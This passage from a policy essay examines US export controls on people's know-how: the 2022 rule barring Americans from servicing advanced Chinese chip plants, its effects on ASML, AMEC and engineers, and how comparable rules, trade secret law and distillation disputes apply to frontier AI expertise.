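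For chips, the department applied a narrower version. It covers people who authorize a delivery to an advanced Chinese plant, make the delivery, or install or service the equipment there. It leaves out clerical work and any production work not directly tied to supplying or servicing a specific item. So an American who repairs an etching machine needs a license, but one who explains in the plant's meetings why too many chips come out faulty may not. That advice could still need a license if it passes on controlled American technical data. The rule may allow the kind of conversation through which much of a plant's tacit knowledge spreads, although newspapers often described it as a ban on Americans working in Chinese chip plants.

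The original rule counted a plant as advanced if it made processors of roughly the 14-nanometer generation or newer, working memory at 18 nanometers or less, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. For some kinds of equipment, an American needs a license even if they don't know whether the plant meets these thresholds.

The Commerce Department based the rule, unusually, on its power to restrict Americans' help with weapons of mass destruction. It informed Americans that working on advanced Chinese chips "could involve" such help. It reasoned that China deliberately mixes civilian and military industry, so an American engineer can't tell where the chips will end up. One commenter on the rule pointed out that no US ally had given its own citizens a similar notice.

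A control on goods covers a machine, its parts and its technical data, but a foreign machine with little American technology can fall outside it. Section 744.6 partly closes that gap by applying to U.S. persons, a term that here also includes any foreigner in the United States.

### Staff leave the plants

ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on silicon, told its US employees to stop serving customers in China while it worked out which plants the rule covered. Whalen's *Western suppliers cut ties with Chinese chipmakers as U.S. curbs bite* reports that the freeze included foreigners living in the United States. ASML could still ship its less sophisticated machines from Europe. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that ASML expected the American measures together to indirectly affect about 5 percent of its backlog.

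KLA and Lam Research, two American toolmakers, also withdrew dozens of support staff from Yangtze Memory, China's top memory chip maker, and paused upgrades of its machines, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*. Applied Materials, another American toolmaker, withdrew staff too.

These departures drew the most attention, but the U.S. person rule probably explains few of them. The rule's chip provisions cover only items outside the EAR, and American machines are under the EAR wherever they are. The new controls on goods already covered the parts, software and technical data that KLA's and Lam's engineers would have brought. Commerce had also put Yangtze Memory on its "unverified list", which restricts purchases of American technology. BNN Bloomberg's *US chip suppliers pull back from China's Yangtze Memory after Biden ban* reported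 at the time that it was unclear which measure had prompted the withdrawal.

The effect of restricting American workers is easier to isolate at Chinese toolmakers, because a ban on American goods does not explain why their American employees would stop work. Naura, the largest of them, took its US employees off product development within days, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*.

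### How Commerce narrowed the rule

On October 28, 2022, three weeks after announcing the chip rule, the Commerce Department explained that the rule covered only authorizing, delivering and servicing (Bureau of Industry and Security, *FAQs for Interim Final Rule*, 2022). The law firm ArentFox Schiff complained in *Just the Facts*, "This would have been a nice thing to know on October 7." By the time the FAQs appeared, companies had already taken people off the job whom the rule may never have covered.

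Commenters had objected that the rule covered Americans who worked in China for American, South Korean or Taiwanese companies. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* exempted people who work for companies based in the United States or a list of friendly countries, unless a Chinese company owns most of the employer. The bureau said it did not want to undermine Americans' ability to work for such companies. It also extended the rule from China and Macau to every country under a US arms embargo.

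Commerce also advised multinationals that they can keep Americans on staff if those employees stay out of the restricted deals. But a company may not protect its American executives by keeping them ignorant of the deals, because avoiding the knowledge can itself be a violation.

The exemption took effect on November 17, 2023. The table shows who has needed a license to service a foreign machine in a Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced chips, when the machine is outside the EAR.

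| Engineer | From October 2022 | From November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| American employed by the machine's Dutch maker | Yes | No |
| American employed by a Chinese company | Yes | Yes |
| American freelancer working for both | Yes | Only for the Chinese company's work |
| Dutch engineer living in the Netherlands | No | No |
| Former American, now a Chinese citizen living in China | No | No |

The exemption ended the disadvantage the rule had created for American engineers inside ASML, but it also removed most of the rule's control over foreign equipment makers. The US government had to ask those companies' governments to restrict them instead. In April 2024 it was pressing the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing machines in China that they had sold before Dutch controls took effect that January, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls* (2024).

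### Executives who had to choose

The remaining restriction falls mainly on Americans at Chinese companies. Jeong's *What about US export controls* reports that the Wall Street Journal found 43 Americans in senior posts at 16 Chinese chip companies. The rule could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives, according to *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms* (Gordon, 2022).

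The best-known is Gerald Yin, who founded AMEC, a maker of machines that etch circuits into silicon. Born in Beijing, he earned a doctorate in California, worked for two decades at Intel, Lam Research and Applied Materials, and became a US citizen. In 2004 he moved to Shanghai with 15 Silicon Valley engineers and started the company. When the rule came out, six of its other top managers and researchers were also Americans, according to Mezha.Media.

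AMEC said at the time that its business was "operating as normal". Yin stayed on as chairman and eventually changed his citizenship. The company's annual report for 2022 listed him as American and its report for 2024 listed him as Chinese, according to Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026). In January 2026 AMEC announced that Yin, 82, would sell about 7 percent of his shares to pay taxes connected with the change of citizenship.

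Two other AMEC executives resigned instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two execs of China-based chipmaking tools producer resign to meet U.S. requirements*. Their resignations cut the company's core technical team from nine people to seven, but AMEC said this would not hinder its work.

AMEC's results show no sign of harm from the rule. It completed its first machine for depositing thin films in November 2022, a month after the rule, and its revenue rose by about 44 percent in the first half of 2025. But Chinese plants that could no longer buy the best American machines had to buy more Chinese ones. The equipment bans therefore probably raised AMEC's sales while the U.S. person rule caused it to lose staff, and its growth figures reflect both effects.

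### Engineers from Taiwan and South Korea

China's chip companies also got this know-how by hiring from American, Taiwanese and South Korean competitors, which helped build SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Top Chip Toolmaker Directs U.S. Engineers to Suspend Work*. SMIC's most important recruit was probably Liang Mong-song, a Taiwanese engineer who had worked at TSMC, the world's leading chipmaker, and then at Samsung. He became co-chief executive in 2017, and SMIC was making 14-nanometer chips in volume about two years later.

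In July 2022, three months before the rule, the analysis firm TechInsights reported that SMIC had made a 7-nanometer chip, which was past the rule's threshold. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a more capable SMIC chip of that generation.

Taiwan and South Korea use their own laws to keep engineers from taking secrets to China. Since 2022, people who take Taiwan's core chip technology abroad have faced up to 12 years in prison, and in 2025 Taiwan investigated SMIC and other Chinese companies for recruiting there illegally. South Korean prosecutors have brought several cases over memory chips. In December 2025 they charged former Samsung employees with passing a manufacturing process to the Chinese company ChangXin Memory, and alleged that one of them had copied out hundreds of steps by hand. Because these laws mainly protect secrets, an engineer who takes only skills abroad is much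 harder to prosecute, as Britain found with its pilots.

### Former ASML staff and the Shenzhen prototype

The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML sells. Each costs about $250 million and weighs around 180 tons. ASML says it has never sold one to China, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*.

*Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (Reuters, December 2025) reported that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The team finished it in early 2025, and it filled almost an entire factory floor. According to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), the engineers worked under false names and used parts from older ASML machines. Semafor also quoted a China specialist who blamed the Dutch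 authorities for a "massive security failure". Asia Times reported that Huawei was coordinating a wider effort by thousands of engineers.

The prototype produced EUV light but no working chips. Reuters' sources said that Beijing wanted chips by 2028 but that 2030 was more realistic. Like the British builders who carefully copied a laser and could not get it to run, the team still seems a long way from a machine that works reliably. In a separate project, a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source in October 2026, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. Commercial machines use several hundred watts, and Li put the Chinese source three to five years from mass production.

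Section 744.6 could not have stopped the Shenzhen engineers unless some of them were Americans. The ban on selling EUV machines mattered more. China had a team with inside experience but no complete machine to take apart, and years later it still had no EUV chips.

### What the evidence can separate

China has also started mass-producing its own immersion machines, which use a longer wavelength of light than EUV but can still make fairly advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares a Chinese target of five machines a year with ASML's 130, and finds Chinese companies much stronger in etching and deposition. Yin and his colleagues had brought American experience of etching to AMEC 18 years before the rule, while the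 United States never specialized in lithography to the same degree. This fits the idea that experienced people matter, but by 2022 the Americans at AMEC had been teaching their colleagues for a long time.

Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security told Whalen in 2022 that the U.S. person rule would lead to "a degradation over time" in China's abilities, not just freeze them. No public evidence shows such a decline. China might still have advanced faster without the rule, but the available evidence is not enough to tell how much faster. Washington imposed the equipment bans and the U.S. person rule within a week of each other, on many of the same plants. Researchers would need to know how many Americans left each plant, what jobs they did, and how the share of working chips changed afterwards to separate the effects of the two measures. Neither the companies nor the U.S. government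 has published this information.

The U.S. person rule seems to have been weaker than the equipment bans, judging by cases where only one of them applied. The rule disrupted ASML for a few weeks or months and caused Naura and AMEC to lose some American staff. The equipment bans have kept EUV machines out of China altogether, though the EUV ban began several years before 2022 and depended on the Dutch.

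### The case for the rule and against it

Supporters can argue that the rule was quick to impose because Washington needed nobody's agreement to restrict its own citizens, whereas the Dutch controls on ASML's immersion machines came almost a year later. They can also argue that people are a chokepoint, since a machine is of little use without somebody who can keep it running. Chamorro, a Washington consultant, made this point to the Wall Street Journal, and the history of the laser supports it. Withdrawing people has the most effect when they are few and hard to replace, as the engineers who tune newly installed machines often are.

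The rule's main weakness is that it covers few people. ASML could send Dutch engineers, and a Chinese company that loses an American can hire a Taiwanese engineer or promote someone the American trained. Many commenters on the rule warned that foreign companies would stop using American products to avoid US controls. The same incentive applied to staff, since a Korean or Japanese company with Chinese customers had reason to prefer engineers without American passports. The Commerce Department largely removed that incentive in 2023 by giving up control over Americans at such companies.

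Americans at Chinese companies still have an incentive to give up their citizenship. The United States has also lost by this, because an American engineer in Shanghai still has ties to the country and obligations under its law. When Yin gave up his citizenship, he ended most of those obligations and kept his job. He would still need a license to pass on controlled American technology, but the U.S. person rule no longer applied to him.

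The rule also mostly affects Chinese-Americans, because they are the Americans most likely to take senior jobs in Chinese chip companies. Many had built their careers in China lawfully, and they got five days' notice. The rule applies based on legal status, regardless of how much a person knows. An engineer who spent six years at Intel on a work visa and went home to Shanghai is free to service foreign machines there, but a colleague with the same experience who became an American citizen needs a license, which Commerce will probably refuse.

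## Frontier AI expertise and the rules that reach it

The engineers who left China's chip plants in 2022 had worked on heavy machines from a handful of suppliers. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) depends on the chips those machines make, but building a model is mostly software work, and people can email software abroad. The United States has no licensing system written for AI expertise. Officials instead apply chip controls, arms rules and trade secret law, but some of the most valuable knowledge falls outside all three.

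### What a frontier laboratory knows

| Part of the know-how | Can people write it down? | How it usually leaves | What the receiver still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published ideas | They already have | Papers and open code | Data, chips and experience with large training runs |
| Unpublished methods | Mostly | Staff who change jobs, theft | A sense of which methods suit its own chips and data |
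| Engineering and research judgment | Only in part | Hiring, advice, access to capable models | Practice on its own problems |
| The model itself | Yes, as a file | Theft; distillation copies some of its abilities | The means to build a better one |

Most of the basic ideas behind frontier AI are public. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Laboratories are more secretive about how they choose training data, what settings they use and which promising approaches failed. They could write nearly all of this down, and often do for their own staff.

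Judgment is harder to record. Researchers have to decide which experiments should get scarce chips, tell whether a small improvement is real, and work out why a training run on thousands of chips has gone wrong. The biggest runs are so expensive that few people have managed one. As with Collins's lasers, a newcomer who has all the documents may not know which details matter.

But AI experiments are easier to repeat than the lasers were to build. An AI experiment is a program, so a colleague who has the code, data and settings can repeat it almost exactly, without learning a manual skill such as filing an electrode by eye. The trained model is even easier to copy. It consists of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts, and a thief with the file and enough chips could run it without understanding how it was made.

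### Can a model pass on skill?

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could teach hands-on skills to beginners. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a set of biology tasks on their own. They randomly assigned about half to use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest to use the internet without AI.

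Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing cells (69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

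Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows what a practiced person's hands do. The models also gave wrong answers that beginners lacked the absorptive capacity to recognize. Still, more beginners in both groups learned to grow cells than the researchers had expected, although people usually learn this from a mentor. The trial used models that are now more than a year old, so it is a poor guide to what current models can teach.

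In AI research, a model can take part in the work directly instead of helping a beginner do it. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) wrote eight tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models, to measure how well models choose AI experiments and interpret the results. The model being tested only described the experiments it wanted. A separate AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single chip.

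They also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same chip, the same coding assistant and the same limits, and the best attempt on each task became the standard. The main measure was

compute multiplier = chip hours the best expert needed ÷ chip hours the model needed to reach the same score.

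Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could do in about 17 chip hours what took the expert 40. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The tasks were tidier than real research because each had a clear score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The strongest human experts measured how much results varied by luck before trusting a small gain. One of the best models rarely did this. None of the model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, and neither did the human submissions.

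Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether models can choose problems worth solving, and other evidence suggests that people are still better at this. Anthropic built a test from researchers' preferences between pairs of AI safety proposals. Other researchers agreed with its answers 77 percent of the time, and models agreed less often. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what scientists went on to publish. The models matched the broad directions of each field but fell far behind in concrete approaches.

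### What follows if judgment is for rent

A company that pays for access to a strong model also gets some research judgment, and it gains more if its own staff are weaker. A team half as efficient as the TasteVal experts would get 4.6 times as much out of the chips it uses for experiments with Opus 5.5, if the result applied to its own work and the team could carry out the experiments. The team would still have to notice bad advice, which the biology beginners often failed to do.

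This could weaken controls on people. A Chinese laboratory that cannot hire an American researcher might get much of the same advice from a model, and no individual would need a license to give it. The seller could still cut the customer off, and American AI companies already restrict access from China. A customer that loses access keeps the results of its experiments but gets no more advice, much as Haiti would lose the help of Vectus's pilots if the company withdrew them.

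It could also weaken chip controls, since choosing experiments better saves chips. But the TasteVal figure covers only experiments run one after another on a single chip, and the final training of a large model needs enormous computing power however well its makers chose their experiments. American laboratories also use their best models before anyone else can buy access to them, so rented judgment may keep a rival from falling further behind without helping it catch up.

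### Hiring and advising

AI labs lose know-how to each other whenever staff change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and built a direct competitor. California generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a rival, so an engineer can leave one San Francisco lab and immediately start work at another. Even an engineer who takes no files can tell the new team that an approach failed, which may save it months of work.

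Chinese companies recruit from the same laboratories, and an engineer on a work visa stops counting as a U.S. person after going home.

Governments also want advisers who understand AI, and the same skills can serve different clients. Palantir's engineers help Ukraine's armed forces use their data, while the Americans in Project Raven hacked phones for the UAE. An AI specialist in a friendly ministry can help it judge suppliers' claims and decide what its staff should learn to do themselves. But the specialist's employer may also want to sell the ministry a model, so governments have reason to hire some experts of their own.

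### The theft of Google's files

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Ding had discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own company in China while still at Google. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

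Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. As evidence, prosecutors cited his application to a Shanghai talent program, in which he promised to help China reach international standards in computing power. On August 20, 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria found this evidence insufficient and threw out the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He let the trade secret convictions stand, although he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

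Each trade secret count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing.

On October 19, the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Beijing investor in start-ups, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The US government accuses them of taking part in or supporting the theft of Google trade secrets. The sanctions restrict Americans from investing in them.

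In the trade secret case against Ding, prosecutors could trace the files he had uploaded and did not have to show that anyone had used them. They would have had far less evidence if he had only remembered how Google's engineers worked and described it to colleagues in Shanghai. The law was also slow. More than four years passed between the first uploads and the sentence, and AI hardware changed a great deal in that time.

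### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger model. A company sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to answer similarly. If the answers include reasoning steps, the new model may learn some of those too, just as a model trained on Ukraine's labelled images picks up part of a drone operator's skill. The company never sees the stronger model's weights and doesn't need to know how it was built.

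Companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee in April 2026 that Anthropic had identified more than 24,000 accounts that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used for over 16 million exchanges (Toner, 2026). That is an average of only about 670 exchanges per account, which may help explain why the accounts were hard to spot.

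On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused those companies and three others, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of copying American models in bulk. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies wrote that the companies had hidden their traffic behind resellers known as "transfer stations" and had shared subscriptions among teams of developers, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. They accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique but called it the "critical core" of these companies' work.

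The agencies support that last claim mainly with the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence of how much the data improved the Chinese models. Some of their details also look wrong. They list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The accusation of large-scale copying is still plausible, especially as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported it.

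China's foreign ministry rejected the claims as smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry called distillation neutral and common, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). China has a point about double standards, but many Chinese models are open for anyone to download, whereas the American companies allege that customers got around blocks. The ministry's reply did not address this difference.

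### Commerce's statement on AI training

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licenses to export certain model weights as well as advanced chips. The Trump administration dropped it on May 13, 2025, before companies had to comply. The department had not formally repealed it by mid-2026 but was not enforcing it, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

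On the same day in May, the department explained how its older rules could apply to AI training, in BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security. Most of the statement is about chips, but one part covers people. An American may need a license if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Is the American providing "support", or doing any contract, service or job, that may help to train an AI model?
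2. Is the training for a party with its headquarters in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo?
3. Does the American know this?
4. Does the American also know that somebody will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence?

Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that something is true, as well as deliberately avoiding the facts. BIS also warned that it could add foreign companies to the Entity List for supporting such training, even if they had broken no rule.

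The fourth question makes the statement much narrower than the chip-plant rule of 2022, which applied to advanced Chinese plants whatever their chips were for. It is also the hardest to answer, because a general-purpose model can summarize intercepted messages as easily as customer complaints, and the engineer who helped train it may never learn who uses it. An American who works on a shopping assistant probably needs no license, but one who joins a laboratory that openly works with China's intelligence services almost certainly does.

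For work that falls between these cases, a cautious lawyer would probably advise turning the job down. The statement may therefore deter more work than it forbids, as the chip-plant rule did when ASML stopped its American staff from serving Chinese customers. There appears to be no public case against an AI engineer under the statement.

### Other rules that apply

Export rules can also apply inside the United States. If a company there shows controlled technology to a foreign employee, the EAR treat this as an export to the employee's home country, known as a "deemed export". Permanent residents and refugees are exempt. The rule covers some chip designs but not published research, and most methods for training models are not on the control list. A Chinese citizen on a work visa can therefore learn a great deal at an American AI company without a license.

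Trade secret law protects this information instead, whatever the nationality of the person who takes it. The owner must have kept it secret, and it must have value because it is secret. An employee's general skill belongs to the employee, and courts have to decide which knowledge is general skill and which is a trade secret.

Since November 19, 2026, Commerce has also required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been renting chips overseas without importing them. Under the May 2025 statement, a supplier to such a data center needed a license only if it knew of a use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

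The new rule limits know-how only indirectly, by restricting access to the chips engineers need to run experiments and improve their judgment. The Business Times (2026) reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Moonshot already has skilled staff, so if this report is right, it lacks chips more than expertise.

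China tries to keep its experts at home. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear they would reveal confidential information. The Information, a technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports. Such limits are easy to enforce at an airport, but they do not stop experts from sharing what they know on a video call, and they give Chinese researchers abroad a reason not to return.

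### One engineer, several clients

Suppose an American engineer spent five years at a frontier laboratory, where she learned to keep large training runs stable, and left without taking any documents. A former colleague with the same experience is an Indian citizen who has moved back to Bengaluru. If neither reveals the laboratory's trade secrets or passes on controlled technology, US export rules would probably apply to them as follows.

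| What the engineer does | American | Indian colleague in Bengaluru |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a paper on stable training | No license | No license |
| Explains machine learning in general to an allied defense ministry | Normally no license | No license |
| Helps that ministry adapt a model to choose targets | State Department license, as a defense service | No license |
| Trains a Chinese company's team to build a shopping assistant | Probably no license | No license |
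| Trains the same team, knowing that military intelligence will use the model | Commerce license, which officials would probably refuse | No license |

If the ministry were British or Australian and both sides were approved, the AUKUS exemption might remove the need for a State Department license. If the Chinese students were soldiers, the lessons could count as military training under the ITAR, and the department would refuse permission.

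The Chinese company can read the engineer's paper, so a ban on teaching would withhold only what the paper leaves out, such as her advice when the company's training run fails. That may well be the most valuable part. But the Indian colleague could give the same advice, so the American rule protects the knowledge only as long as people like him are unwilling to teach or hard to find.

### Where the comparison with arms breaks down

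Nationality matters less in most arms cases because armies train mainly their own citizens, whereas American AI laboratories recruit from around the world. MacroPolo, a US think tank, found that slightly more of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China than in the United States. Some of those educated in China have since become U.S. citizens or permanent residents, but a rule limited to U.S. persons would stop covering many of the others once they left the country.

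AI researchers, unlike Ukraine's serving drone instructors, work for private companies or for universities that reward publishing. A government that tried to license their conversations would have to supervise much of a scientific field, including work on making AI safer.

AI secrets also lose their value quickly. Suppose the advantage from an unpublished method halves every six months. A quarter of it remains after a year, and only about 3 percent after 30 months, the length of the job ban for former US intelligence staff. A short delay before changing jobs would then protect most of the advantage, and extending it would add little protection while costing the employee income. Judgment probably stays useful longer than any single method, though people will need to supply less of it if models keep improving as TasteVal suggests.

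American courts have also limited the government's power to restrict speech. In the 1990s, when the government licensed exports of encryption software much as it did weapons, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his code. An appeals panel ruled for him in 1999. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. A ban on publishing AI research would face the same free speech challenge.

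Teaching a particular foreign client is easier to restrict than publication. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training and expert advice for designated terrorist groups, even when the skills taught were lawful. A Chinese technology company is not a terrorist group, so the ruling is an imperfect precedent, but it suggests that a narrow rule on services would be more likely to survive a court challenge than a broad one on publication.

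Finally, controls can push experts toward the country whose access to their expertise the controls are meant to limit. In 1950 the United States withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at Caltech, over alleged Communist ties, and kept him in the country under restrictions for five years. He went to China in 1955 and led its missile program. The chip-plant rule put similar but milder pressure on Gerald Yin of AMEC to give up his US citizenship.

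### Proposals for control

Commerce could drop the military test and require a license whenever an American helps a Chinese company train a frontier model, whatever its purpose. Engineers would then know whether they needed a license without having to guess who might later use the model. But the rule would also stop harmless work and, like the chip-plant rule, would not cover engineers of other nationalities. It would be more effective if allies with large AI workforces, such as Britain and Canada, adopted it too.

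Congress could require senior staff of frontier laboratories to report foreign jobs, as former intelligence officers must, or to wait before taking them. But intelligence officers accepted their duties in return for access to state secrets, and AI engineers have made no such agreement. A paid delay would be fairer. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind already pays some departing staff in Britain not to work for competitors for up to a year. Companies might welcome a legal duty for a worse reason, which is that it would make it harder for their staff to leave for American competitors.

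Laboratories could tighten their internal security. Ding uploaded files for about a year, and closer monitoring and narrower access might have stopped him much sooner. These measures would also protect model weights, which are a more tempting target. Narrower access would slow research, though, since teams work faster when they can read each other's results. Managers might also watch foreign-born staff more closely than others, which would be unfair and might drive good people away.

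The US agencies advised AI companies to make distillation harder by looking for suspicious patterns of use, sharing what they find, and subtly changing the answers they give to suspected copiers. Sharing information seems sensible, because a customer blocked by one company can move to another. Changing the answers is riskier, because a company that wrongly suspects an honest customer would be secretly selling that customer deliberately worse work, perhaps in medicine or engineering. Openly refusing to answer would be more honest, although a copier would then know to switch accounts.

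The government could **license model weights**, as the Commerce Department's abandoned rule of January 2025 would have done for some models. Licensing makes more sense for weights than for most know-how, because weights are a specific file that a laboratory can guard. It would not stop distillation, which requires only the model's answers, and it would achieve little for models that Chinese companies can match with their own.

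Washington could also try to settle the distillation dispute with Beijing. According to Xinhua, the leaders of both countries have agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. Neither government has much reason to give way on distillation, but they might agree on narrower steps, such as acting against resellers that use false identities.
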